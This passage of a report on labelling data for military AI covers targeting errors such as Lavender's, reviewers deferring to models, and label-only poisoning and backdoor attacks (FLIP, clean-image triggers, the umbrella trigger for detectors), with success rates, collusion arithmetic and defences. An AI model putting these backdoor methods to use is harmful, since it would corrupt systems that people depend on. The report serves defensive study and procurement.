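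A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, and that the training data included civil defence workers. If so, the system would have learned to treat rescue workers' communication patterns as signs of a militant. The class definition would be systematically wrong, so an annotator who followed it perfectly would still have produced harmful labels. More data of the same kind would have reinforced the error.

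The magazine also reported that the army checked a sample of several hundred people and found Lavender about 90 per cent accurate. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result, and the true accuracy would be lower, as recall was in the example of the vehicles under netting. Even at 90 per cent, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would be wrongly marked.

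Other reported errors had different causes. The system sometimes marked people who were using a phone that had once belonged to a militant, because its records were outdated. Sources said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. The short review and the acceptance of a 10 per cent error rate were human decisions that better labels would not have changed.

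The Israeli military disputes this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. Outsiders can't tell who is right without access to the training data. The claim about civil defence workers is specific and plausible, but it comes from one anonymous source.

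### Inquiries into mistaken strikes

No public finding from an inquiry into a mistaken strike in 2025 or 2026 appears to trace the error to training labels. The findings point to other causes. For example, the Israeli military's inquiry concluded that the shell that hit the Holy Family Church in Gaza in July 2025 had gone off course.

The deadliest case was a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. According to the New York Times, a preliminary US inquiry found that officers had chosen the target using outdated intelligence. The building had once been part of a neighbouring military base. Even a model trained on perfect labels could have identified the building correctly without detecting that it was now a school.

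This absence of findings is only weak evidence that labels have caused no harm. To find a labelling error, investigators would need to know which version of a model produced the alert, what data it was trained on and who labelled that data. Published summaries rarely include any of this. Investigators can also stop once they find that an officer should have checked the target, without asking why the model suggested it.

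### When human review catches the error

Human review works best against obvious false alarms, such as a shed reported as a truck. It also works when the reviewer has information the model lacked, such as a sharper image or a second sensor. In a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty in North Carolina, soldiers looked at the same satellite images as the AI before confirming that its target was a decommissioned tank, according to a Bloomberg account excerpted in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

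When targets are rare, careful review can greatly increase the share of alerts that are correct. Suppose reviewers check the better model's 145 or so alerts, reject nine out of ten false alarms, and wrongly reject one in ten of the real launchers. That leaves about 40 launchers and ten false alarms, which raises the share of correct alerts from 31 to 80 per cent. But the reviewers also reject four or five real launchers, and they can't recover the five that the model missed, because those never produced an alert.

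That calculation assumes that reviewers judge for themselves. Penquitt and colleagues' annotators, however, tended to accept a class that was already on the screen. Radiologists showed a similar tendency in a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The most experienced group classified mammograms correctly 82 per cent of the time when the software's suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent. The radiologists were told that the suggestions came from AI, so they were deferring to a machine rather than a colleague.

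Reviewers are more likely to defer to a model when they have little time. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson's reporting, states that the number of targets Maven could process in a day rose from about 1,000 to 5,000 after the military added large language models. Manson said that the ability to cross-check targets was eroding. If 50 reviewers each worked eight hours a day, they would have 24 minutes per target at the old rate and less than five at the new one.

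A model's record can also make reviewers less careful. If 99 out of 100 alerts are right, reviewers may stop checking closely and accept the wrong one. They may instead get used to rejecting alerts if only 17 per cent are right, and dismiss a real launcher.

Systematic label errors are the hardest for reviewers to catch, because reviewers may make the same mistake as the model. If the labelling guide treats an inflatable decoy as a real launcher, an analyst trained on the same guide will confirm the alert. If annotators overlooked vehicles under netting, the model won't report them, and reviewers who see only alerts will never look there. To find those vehicles, someone must search images in which the model detected nothing.

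## Labels corrupted on purpose

A hostile annotator can choose which labels to get wrong, and so can produce the systematic errors that harm a model most. But the annotator controls little else. The customer supplies the images or recordings, engineers choose and train the model, and other people usually label most of the dataset. An annotator can't add a mark to a training image or slip in new examples, and often doesn't know what kind of model the labels are for. Researchers call poisoning that changes only the labels a label-only attack.

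Such an attacker might have any of three aims.

| Aim | What the finished model does | Effect on an ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| General degradation | Makes more mistakes of every kind | The overall score falls |
| Failure on one class | Misses or misnames one kind of object | The score for that class falls, but the overall score may hardly change |
| Backdoor | Works normally until a chosen feature, the trigger, appears in the input | Little or none, unless the test images contain the trigger |

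### Making a model worse, or blind to one class

Lowering a model's overall performance is the crudest aim of label corruption and the easiest to notice. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports the effect of changing between 5 and 20 per cent of the labels in two collections of small images. With 20 per cent changed, one simple model lost seven percentage points of accuracy on handwritten digits, while a different type of model lost less than one point on the same digits at every rate tested.

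Carefully chosen label changes do more damage than random ones. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, found that such changes to 5 per cent of labels could reduce a model's accuracy or make its training unstable. However, their attacker could see inside the model and choose new labels at every round of training. A labelling firm delivers its labels before training starts and normally never sees the model.

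An enemy would probably gain more from making a model fail on one class. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) trained a model to recognise vehicles from sounds recorded at road junctions in Melbourne, then relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars and trained a new model. Those recordings were 0.5 per cent of the dataset, but about a quarter of the trucks in the training set. The new model classified 95.7 per cent of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent.

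These results call for caution because the figures are inconsistent. Trucks made up 2.7 per cent of the recordings, so if the original model had recognised most of them, failing to recognise nearly all of them should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. The original model may already have been bad at recognising trucks. Dahme also reports a test with 192 relabelled trucks, although the training set contained only about 182.

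The paper's main argument is still sound. A high overall score can hide complete failure on a rare class, as in the earlier example of missile launchers labelled as trucks. Rare military targets are therefore the easiest classes to sabotage without changing the overall score.

### Backdoors planted with labels alone

Conventional backdoor attacks alter both images and labels. The attacker might put a small sticker on pictures of trucks and label them "deer", so the model learns to associate the sticker with deer. Customers who kept control of their own images seemed safe from such attacks.

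Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, showed that an attacker who changes only the training labels can make a model misclassify pictures that carry a chosen pattern, called a trigger. They tested their method, FLIP, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. The trigger was a faint pattern of stripes over the whole picture. After they changed 1,500 labels, or 3 per cent, the model classified 99.8 per cent of striped trucks as deer. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 92.4 to 89.9 per cent.

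A program searched for a combination of wrong labels that would affect training in much the same way as striped pictures, although the training set contained none. When the researchers instead picked 1,500 images at random, the trigger worked only 23 per cent of the time.

The trigger can also be something already present in some images. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) gives the example of cloudy weather. If every training picture taken under cloud has the same false label, the model may learn to give that label to any image that shows cloud. An attacker could then wait for a cloudy day instead of tampering with the camera.

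The experiments used a pattern of brightness in one corner of the picture as the trigger, rather than something as familiar as clouds. The researchers changed 5 per cent of the labels and measured how often the trigger worked, in pictures that already had the pattern and in pictures they had slightly altered to add it.

| Images and model | Pattern already present | Pattern added |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, simple network | 61% | 77% |
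| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 90% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformer | 63% | 39% |

Without an attack, the false label would have come up about 10 per cent of the time. The backdoors worked, but much less reliably than FLIP's. The paper also concedes that complicated data augmentation could severely disrupt the pattern. Augmentation is a routine part of training in which images are randomly changed, for example by cropping or rotating them, so that the model handles variety better.

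Later work has made label-only backdoors much stronger. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, used a neural network to find a feature that occurs naturally in the images and is easy for a model to learn. On CIFAR-10, the resulting trigger worked 98.5 per cent of the time after they changed about 45 labels, or roughly one in a thousand. They also tested five training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels, and none was an effective defence. Those methods mostly assume that errors are random, whereas the false labels here all train the model to make the same false association.

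### Object detectors and radio signals

All of those models assign one label to a whole picture. Military models more often find several objects in a large scene, and such models are harder to attack. *BadDet+* (2026) says earlier backdoors in object detectors had limited effect in practice, partly because researchers had tested them only with the trigger in a fixed position on the object.

*AutoDetect* (2025) concludes that military object detection systems are vulnerable to an established attack that adds a patch to training images and changes their labels, but that the attack needs a high share of poisoned data. Patch size seemed to make no difference, which suggests that the wrong labels caused the errors and the patch had little effect. If so, the result was closer to general degradation than to a working backdoor, and an ordinary test could well have revealed the problem.

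The strongest evidence that a label-only backdoor can work on a detector comes from *CIS-BA*, by Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025). Their trigger was an arrangement of two ordinary objects, a person holding an umbrella overhead. They altered labels in 1,779 of the 118,287 training images in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, either deleting the person's label or changing it to "stop sign". They then used the altered labels to fine-tune two widely used detectors that others had already trained.

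The researchers tested the detectors on videos of real people with umbrellas, filmed in different light and from up to 17 metres away. The attack worked in about 99 per cent of frames when the person held the umbrella steadily, and in at least 95 per cent on average when the position varied. The detectors' ordinary scores fell by less than one point. The backdoor also activated when the umbrella wasn't in the right position, in 0.5 to 3.9 per cent of frames on average, which a careful tester might notice.

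This attack needed no digital tampering during or after training, and it still worked with an existing model. But the scenes were filmed from the ground, and the people in them appeared fairly large. Zhao and colleagues found that the part of one detector that processes the finest detail did not respond to the trigger, probably because it covers too small an area at once to include both the person and the umbrella. Detectors rely on that part for small objects, so the attack may work less well on satellite images, where a vehicle is only a few pixels across.

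The nearest test on radio signals required more than false labels. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) simulated an attack on a model that identifies how a transmitter encodes data in a radio wave. The attacker distorted 5 per cent of the signals before they were recorded and also changed the labels. The distortion then worked as a trigger about 95 per cent of the time at a moderate noise level. An annotator doesn't control the transmitter, but a foreign military does if the training set consists of recordings of its own radios. It would then need control of only the labels to complete the attack.

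### How well the laboratory results carry over

Jha and colleagues tested their attack under less favourable conditions, and it often became much weaker. In each case below, they changed 1,500 labels in CIFAR-10.

| Condition | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|
| Attacker knows all the training images and the type of model | 99.8% |
| Attacker knows only 40% of the images | 74.1% |
| Attacker knows only 20% of the images | 21.8% |
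| Trigger is three coloured pixels instead of stripes | 29.9% |
| Customer adapts a large existing model | 40.2% |
| Customer removes suspicious examples with a filter called SPECTRE | 1.7% |

Real projects usually meet several of these conditions. Each annotator sees only a fraction of the images, developers usually start from an existing model, and some developers filter the data. But two simpler filters did little to stop the attack, so the protection depends on which filter the customer uses.

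Limited access to the images may not remain much of an obstacle. With access to 10 per cent of CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues got their trigger to work 90.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.4 per cent for FLIP. On a similar collection with 100 classes, the figures were 68.2 and 1.3 per cent. In a small in-house team, one person could well label a tenth of a dataset. But the experiment assumed that no second annotator or reviewer corrected any of the false labels before they reached the finished training set.

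The attacker must also get the trigger in front of the model. FLIP's stripes and the features used by Xu and colleagues were digital changes to the input. The attacker would need access to a drone's video feed to add them, and could then do simpler things, such as cutting the feed. Natural features and arrangements of objects are more practical triggers, but they have to occur often enough in the training images. The umbrella attack became reliable only when more than about 0.9 per cent of the images contained the arrangement and had false labels.

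### Three annotators for every item

Dividing the work matters even more when several people label the same item. The earlier calculation for rented accounts also applies to colluding annotators. If they make up 5 per cent of a large pool, and three people chosen at random vote on each item, the share of labels that the colluders can be sure of deciding is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or about 0.7 per cent, against 5 per cent without voting.

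The colluders can't choose which 0.7 per cent of the labels they determine. FLIP needed 1,500 particular labels, and the colluders would determine about 11 of them. The umbrella attack needed false labels on more than 1,000 images, and the colluders would determine the labels of about 13 of the 1,779 suitable ones.

The colluders would also leave evidence in the labelling records. For every item assigned to two or three colluders, about 19 are assigned to one colluder and two honest annotators, who outvote the colluder. If the colluders gave the false answer every time, they would disagree with their colleagues about 1,900 times for every 100 labels they corrupted.

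The newer attack by Xu and colleagues is harder to rule out because it needs so few labels. In a set of 50,000 images, the colluders would decide about 360 labels, far more than the 45 or so that were enough in the experiment. But the researchers chose their 45 from nearly the whole dataset. The colluders could use only the 360 images they happened to be assigned together, and they might not know which ones those were, so it is unclear whether the attack would still work.

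The calculation also assumes that honest annotators get every label right. Suppose two models of tank look so alike that honest annotators confuse them 20 per cent of the time. With three honest annotators, the majority is wrong on 10.4 per cent of these tanks. If 5 per cent of annotators always give the wrong answer on purpose, that rises to 14.5 per cent. The colluders add about four percentage points instead of 0.7, because one colluder and one honest annotator who makes a mistake are now enough for a wrong majority.

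A small pool of annotators can be safer, but it can also be much riskier. If two of 40 annotators collude, only about 0.4 per cent of items go to both of them. But if just ten of the 40 can read radar images, and both colluders are among those ten, 6.7 per cent of radar items go to both. Voting then gives the least protection to the firm's most specialised work, which may also be its most sensitive.

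### Reviewers, administrators and the labelling guide

Voting does not protect against people who can change a label after the vote. A reviewer with the final say on a tenth of the tiles decides about 14 times as many labels as the colluding annotators in the first example. The reviewer also sees what the annotators have drawn and can choose which boxes to delete. A second reviewer would catch some of these changes, but many projects can afford to have only a sample reviewed twice.

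Most of the experiments give the attacker the access of an administrator who can change every label in the finished file, although several of the papers mention crowd workers or outside annotators as the motivation. Zhao and colleagues, for example, assume that the customer has outsourced only the labelling, but their attacker searches the labels of the entire training set for suitable images. An administrator could do this easily, but someone who sees one tile at a time would find it nearly impossible.

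El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that, for the same total number of changed labels, an attacker who could reach more of the data sometimes did more damage than one who changed a larger share of a smaller part. An administrator can also alter the test labels to match the corrupted training labels. If trucks are labelled as cars in both sets, even a separate score for each class will look normal.

Someone who alters the labelling guide doesn't need to alter the labels. As with the coastal radar, honest annotators would follow the false rule, and a vote among three of them would be unanimous. But everyone on the project reads the guide. They might miss a slightly wrong distance, but they would notice a rule that people holding umbrellas are stop signs. An altered guide is therefore better suited to making a model fail on one class than to planting a backdoor.

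### Whether anyone has done it

Researchers carried out all the attacks described here on their own models. None of the incidents in earlier sections is a confirmed case of sabotage in a defence project. The contributors who sent Scale AI gibberish did so deliberately, but they wanted to be paid and had no evident wish to damage Google's model.

There are good reasons to regard the threat as speculative. An enemy with a person inside a labelling firm could steal the guide and the images, which are useful immediately. A backdoor might take years to work, and would work only if the customer used the false labels, didn't later replace them, and pointed the finished model at the trigger. Camouflage nets and decoys are cheaper and don't require anyone to know how a model was trained. *AutoDetect* itself calls poisoning attacks on object detectors "underdeveloped".

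The opposing argument is that sabotage would be hard to recognise. A missing bounding box around a truck looks the same whether the annotator was tired or hostile, and honest annotators miss thousands of objects. To prove intent, an investigator would need evidence beyond the wrong label, such as identical errors across several accounts, or messages or payments between the people involved. Firms also have little reason to publicise what they find, and defence customers may classify it.

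The lack of an example in these accounts is stronger evidence against some kinds of attack than others. An attack that caused widespread, general degradation would lower test scores and cause disputes over quality, some of which would probably become public. A successful backdoor would do neither, so the lack of a known example is very weak evidence against one.

The sceptics are probably right about the lone annotator, who would need wide knowledge of the dataset and a way around the vote. Their case is weaker for someone who can edit the finished labels, because that person needs no accomplices. An outsider could gain the same access by breaking in. The known harm at Mercor was theft, but an intruder with write access to a label file could also have altered it.

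## How labels are checked

Labelling firms check labels mainly to catch careless work, but these checks are less reliable against sabotage. During the work, a firm can test its annotators and compare their answers. The buyer can inspect a sample of each delivery and later run software over the whole dataset to look for suspicious labels.

### Hidden test items

A hidden test item is a task with a known answer, mixed into an annotator's queue so that it looks like any other. Experts label some images in advance, and software compares each annotator's answers with the experts' labels. If an annotator's accuracy falls below the pass mark, the firm can retrain the person or discard their recent work.

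A short test of an annotator's accuracy is unreliable. Suppose the pass mark is 90 per cent. With 20 test items, an annotator who is right 85 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of passing, and one who is right 95 per cent of the time has about an 8 per cent chance of failing. With 100 items, those chances fall to about 10 per cent and 1 per cent.

The test items also need to be as hard as the real work. If experts choose only clear images, annotators will seem better than they are. To measure missing labels, the experts must find every object in the test image, including small and half-hidden ones, which takes much longer than checking boxes someone else has drawn.

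Hidden test items catch an annotator who lies all the time, but not necessarily one who lies rarely. Suppose one item in 20 is a test, and a hostile annotator mislabels only 20 fuel trucks. If fuel trucks are as common among the test items as in the rest of the data, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 is a test (1 − 0.95²⁰). Even then, the error looks like an ordinary mistake to the firm.

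Annotators can also learn to recognise test items. A person with 40 rented accounts who sees the same image in ten of them can guess it is a test item, because ordinary items usually go to only a few people. Firms therefore have to keep replacing test items, which takes more of their experts' time.

Reviewers need tests too, since their decisions replace the annotators'. A firm can take a correctly labelled tile, delete three boxes, and see whether the reviewer puts them back.

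### Asking several people

If three annotators each have a 90 per cent chance of being right on a two-way choice, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that the majority is right is

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972,

or 97.2 per cent. The error rate falls from 10 per cent to 2.8. With five annotators it falls to 0.9 per cent.

Shared mistakes reduce or remove this gain. In each row below, every annotator is still right 90 per cent of the time.

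| Where the mistakes come from | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|
| All are independent | 97.2% |
| Half are on items that fool everyone | 94.2% |
| All are on items that fool everyone | 90.0% |

In the last case, hiring more annotators does not help, because a decoy that looks exactly like a launcher will fool 11 people as easily as three.

Penquitt and colleagues collected at least 11 votes on the class of each object, and experts then checked a sample. They estimated that 3.0 to 4.4 per cent of the new class labels were wrong, depending on the dataset, compared with 1.4 to 3.9 per cent of the original ones. The samples were too small to show that the new labels were worse, but nothing suggests that the votes made them more accurate.

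The votes were still useful for finding doubtful cases. Proposed classes that experts thought were clearly right had received 74 to 84 per cent of the votes on average. Those they were unsure about averaged 39 to 45 per cent, and those they thought were wrong averaged below 30 per cent. A firm could use these vote shares to decide which objects to send to its few specialists.

### Measuring agreement

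Two annotators can agree most of the time simply because one class is very common. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this.

| | B: launcher | B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: launcher | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| A: other | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They agree on 940 vehicles, or 94 per cent. But each calls 5 per cent of the vehicles launchers, so if they had handed out those labels at random, they would still have agreed 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5 per cent of the time. Kappa compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with this chance agreement, *p*ₑ:

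κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The low score here reflects a real problem, because the annotators agreed on only 20 of the 80 vehicles that at least one of them called a launcher.

Kappa also depends on how common each class is. Two annotators might each recognise 90 per cent of launchers and mistake 2 per cent of other vehicles for launchers. If their mistakes are independent, their kappa is 0.78 when half the vehicles are launchers but 0.42 when only 2 per cent are. The same annotators could therefore meet or miss a contract's required kappa of 0.7 depending on which images they received. A high kappa also does not mean that the labels are right, because two annotators who follow the same bad rule will score 1.

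Kappa doesn't work for missing labels, because nobody can count the empty places where both annotators correctly drew nothing. Capture–recapture, a method from wildlife surveys, can estimate how many objects both annotators missed. Suppose annotator A finds 80 vehicles in a set of tiles, annotator B independently finds 75, and 60 are the same. B found three-quarters of A's vehicles, so B's 75 are probably about three-quarters of all the vehicles, which gives a total of 100. Together they found 95, so about five are still missing. If another 20 vehicles are hidden under netting where neither annotator could see them, the estimate will still be 100, although the true total is 120.

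### The Dawid–Skene method

A majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate annotators' reliability and the true labels together. It works without any known answers, by repeating a few steps:

1. Take the majority answer for each item as a provisional truth.
2. Compare each annotator with it, and estimate how often the person gives each label to each true class.
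3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each possible label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities, until the results stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that an item belongs to a class is proportional to the class's frequency multiplied by each annotator's chance of giving the answer they gave if that class were correct. Suppose trucks and launchers are equally common, and the method has estimated that A is right 95 per cent of the time, and B and C 60 per cent. A says "launcher", and B and C say "truck". The chance of getting these answers is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 if the object is a launcher, and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 if it is a truck. The probability that it is a launcher is therefore 0.152 ÷ (0.152 + 0.018), or 89 per cent, although the majority said "truck".

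Estimates of each annotator's errors can also help a firm find sabotage. A tired annotator makes many kinds of mistake, so someone who labels launchers as trucks but never trucks as launchers stands out if they have labelled enough launchers. An annotator who deliberately mislabels only one item in a thousand will still appear highly accurate.

The basic method assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. If two out of three annotators collude on most items, the method will treat their answers as the truth and rate the honest annotator as unreliable. The same happens if two of them keep accepting a model's wrong suggestions. Hidden test items help because their correct answers don't depend on the majority.

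### Inspecting a delivery

The buyer can use acceptance sampling, which means checking a random sample from each batch and using the result to accept or reject the whole batch. If 1 per cent of the labels were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random labels would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent when *n* reaches 299. Finding no errors in 299 labels therefore supports an error rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. To support a rate below 0.1 per cent, the buyer needs 2,995 labels without an error.

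A rule that allows no errors would reject 78 per cent of batches with an error rate of 0.5 per cent, even though that is half the limit. The buyer could instead check 1,700 labels and allow up to ten errors. This gives the same protection against a batch at the 1 per cent limit, but accepts about three-quarters of batches at 0.5 per cent.

Checking a sample of labels can't reveal objects that annotators failed to label. To measure omissions, inspectors must pick whole image tiles and search them, as the experts who checked xView did. Errors also tend to cluster, because one annotator usually labels a whole tile and some tiles may be especially hard. So 300 labels from six tiles give much less information than 300 labels from 300 tiles.

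The inspectors also make mistakes. If they notice only two-thirds of wrong labels, a clean sample of 299 supports an error rate below 1.5 per cent rather than below 1 per cent. They are likely to notice more if they label the sample themselves before seeing the supplier's answers.

Random sampling is a poor way to find a few planted errors. Suppose someone has corrupted 20 labels out of 100,000, and inspectors check 3,000 at random. The chance that the sample includes any of the 20 is only about 46 per cent (1 − 0.97²⁰). For a 95 per cent chance, they would have to check about 13,900 labels. Finding one planted error would probably make no difference, because one wrong label in 3,000 is well within any normal error limit and looks like an honest mistake.

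### Choosing which labels to check

Inspectors can do much better with the same effort if they know which errors would matter most. Suppose the 20 corrupted labels are launchers that someone labelled as trucks. The inspectors don't know this, but they know that launchers are important and that only long trucks look like them.

| Group | Labels in the batch | Checked in a random sample | Checked in a targeted sample |
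|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as launchers | 200 | 6 | 200 |
| Labelled as long trucks | 4,000 | 120 | 2,000 |
| Everything else | 95,800 | 2,874 | 800 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The random sample will include an average of 0.6 corrupted labels. The targeted sample will include about ten, all showing the same mistake, which should prompt an investigation. Checking every label that says "launcher" would not find any of these, because the corrupted labels say "truck". For each important class, inspectors therefore also need to check the labels of classes that people might confuse it with.

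Sampling labels by class does not always focus checks on the errors with the most serious consequences. Ambulances may be no rarer than tractors in a dataset, but labelling an ambulance as a military vehicle could contribute to an unlawful strike. The buyer's analysts and lawyers can judge better than the labelling firm which confusions would be most serious.

With targeted sampling, inspectors have to weight each group's error rate by the group's size to get an overall error rate. An insider who knows the sampling plan can also put false labels in the groups that are checked least, so the buyer should choose the sample after delivery and always include some labels at random.

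### Dey and Islam's automated audit

After delivery, software can check every label. One simple method is a neighbour test, in which a model turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, so that similar images get similar lists. The program then finds each image's closest neighbours, perhaps 20, and counts how many have a different label. An image labelled "cat" is suspicious if nearly all its neighbours are labelled "dog".

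Dey and Islam (2026) found in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* that the result of the neighbour test depends heavily on which model supplies the features. They used FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes only labels, to corrupt 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels. In one version, the attack was meant to make a model classify dogs as cats when the trigger was present. They ran the test on features from three models and scored it by the chance that a corrupted label ranks as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

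| Source of the features | Score |
|---|---|
| Model trained on the corrupted labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image model that had never seen the labels | 0.967 |
| Model trained on the correct labels | 0.995 |

The corrupted model had learned the false labels, so it placed the mislabelled dogs among the cats, where their labels looked normal. The third model had the same design as the first, and its high score shows that the corrupted labels caused the failure. Using the third model isn't a practical defence, because it requires the correct labels, and a buyer who had those wouldn't need an audit.

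Dey and Islam also tested whether an audit leads to a safer model, by deleting the suspicious images and training again. Their best filter measured each image's DINOv2 features against the average for each class. They compared its results with those of SPECTRE, the filter that had almost stopped the attack in the original FLIP experiments.

| Attack and filter | Images deleted | Ordinary accuracy | How often the trigger worked |
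|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, no filter | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer, class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, no filter | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

SPECTRE works, but it deletes a fifth of the dataset. In a military collection, the deleted images could include many of the few that show a rare target. A more familiar method, which flags images that the trained model fits poorly, performed worse. It would have had to delete more than 29,000 correctly labelled images to catch 90 per cent of the false labels in the dog-to-cat attack.

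After the class-average filter was applied, the trigger still worked 24 to 25 per cent of the time on the three harder pairs: dog to cat, cat to dog and car to truck. At least for dogs, this slightly overstates the attack's remaining effect, because a model trained on clean labels also mistook 6 per cent of the dogs carrying the trigger for cats.

Relabelled images are harder to catch when the two classes look alike. Dey and Islam counted the images in one class whose neighbours were mostly from the other, since an attacker could relabel these without failing the neighbour test. They found no trucks with mostly deer for neighbours, but 265 dogs with mostly cats. A buyer with some trusted labels could make the same count before training to see which classes are most exposed. Two models of tank would probably be much more like the dog and cat pair than the truck and deer pair.

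### When a better score gives a worse model

Better detection scores did not always lead to safer models. On the dog-to-cat attack, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, scored 0.959, and the class-average filter scored 0.951. But when each method deleted the same number of images, the trigger worked 67.3 per cent of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7 per cent after the class-average filter. The score measures how well a method ranks all 50,000 labels, but each method deletes only the images at the top of its list, and Confident Learning put fewer of the false labels there.

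The class-average filter, which was the best one, also failed against an attacker who knew about it. It found only 1.4 per cent of the false labels that the researchers chose to get past it. The neighbour test found 58.5 per cent of the same labels, but using it instead made little difference to the finished model, because catching more false labels eventually stopped helping. Choosing labels to avoid detection did weaken the attack, and after filtering the trigger worked 14 to 24 per cent of the time.

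The audit takes little time. Running DINOv2 over the images took about 8 per cent as long as training the model once, while SPECTRE requires a full extra round of training on the suspect labels.

It is unclear how well this would carry over to military data. All the experiments used one collection of tiny photographs, and DINOv2 had learned from web images that resemble them. Dey and Islam warn that DINOv2 may not group satellite images usefully, but they didn't test this. Radar images are even less like web photographs. A military buyer might do better to train a similar model on its own images, which it could do without labels, but that would need testing too.

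### Finding real errors in object labels

The audits above check one label per image. In object detection the most common error is a missing box, which leaves no label to check. Several tools look for such errors by running a detector over the images and comparing its results with the labels. If the detector finds a car where there is no box, either the detector is wrong or an annotator missed the car.

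Earlier research found that these tools did well on simulated errors, such as boxes that researchers had deleted. Penquitt and colleagues tested three of them on real errors they had found by relabelling four public datasets. They also tried a much simpler approach, which ranks the detector's unmatched detections by its confidence. The table shows how many of the real errors each approach found and how many of its warnings were right. Of the three specialised tools, it includes only the one with the best combined result on each dataset.

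| Dataset | Simple list: errors found | Simple list: warnings right | Best tool: errors found | Best tool: warnings right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 62% | 57% | 34% | 41% |
| Pascal VOC | 54% | 37% | 31% | 43% |
| COCO | 51% | 38% | 33% | 30% |
| Cityscapes | 44% | 28% | 39% | 24% |

The simple list had the best combined result on all four datasets, but it still missed between 38 and 56 per cent of the errors. These results are also somewhat better than a buyer could expect, because the researchers chose each cut-off point using the correct answers, which a buyer wouldn't have.

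Real errors are probably harder to find than randomly deleted boxes, because annotators mostly miss objects that are small or partly hidden, and detectors often miss those too. Random deletion also removes plenty of large, obvious cars, which a detector finds easily.

A buyer can find nearly all the errors by checking every disagreement between the detector and the labels. This caught at least 98 per cent of the errors in each dataset, but only 0.4 to 2 per cent of the disagreements were label errors, so a person would have to check between 50 and 250 disagreements to find one error. This might be worth doing for a few hundred images of a critical target, but not for a million objects.

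### What a buyer can require

The most useful contract term is probably one that requires a full record of who made and changed each label. The record should include every annotator's original answer as well as the final label, because the buyer can't calculate kappa or use Dawid–Skene without the individual answers. It should also include the time of each later change and the label before and after. Hidden tests and voting wouldn't catch an administrator who altered 1,500 labels after the vote, but the record would show every change.

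That works only if the administrator can't also edit the record, so the buyer should keep its own copy and receive updates as the work proceeds. ID numbers can replace the annotators' names, so that a leak of the record doesn't identify them.

The buyer should have a separate team label the test set. The team should start from the raw images, because people who see the supplier's boxes first may accept them. The team also needs a way to check the labelling guide's assumptions, such as a second sensor or reports from the ground.

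Each important class should have its own error limits, one for missing labels and one for wrong labels. This is difficult for rare classes. If inspectors look at 59 launchers and find that the annotators labelled all of them, they can be 95 per cent confident that recall is above 95 per cent. If the batch contains only 20 launchers and all are labelled, they can be equally confident only that recall is above 86 per cent. The buyer may have to combine several deliveries before it can enforce a strict limit.

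Audit rights let the buyer inspect work in progress, including results from the firm's hidden tests, old versions of the labelling guide and any subcontractors. They matter most where the firm uses crowd workers or software suggestions, because neither is visible in the finished labels.

Finally, the contract can make the supplier redo bad work at its own cost. The redo should cover the whole failed batch. If a 3 per cent sample contains 50 errors and the supplier corrects only those 50, roughly 1,600 others will remain. But the supplier shouldn't have to pay when the buyer's guide was vague or wrong, so the contract should name someone to settle such disputes. Suppliers will also raise their prices to cover the risk, which is reasonable if the buyer gets better labels.

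### Official guidance and published contract terms

The main Western guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It is voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says that defence contractors and owners of national security systems are "encouraged" to review it.

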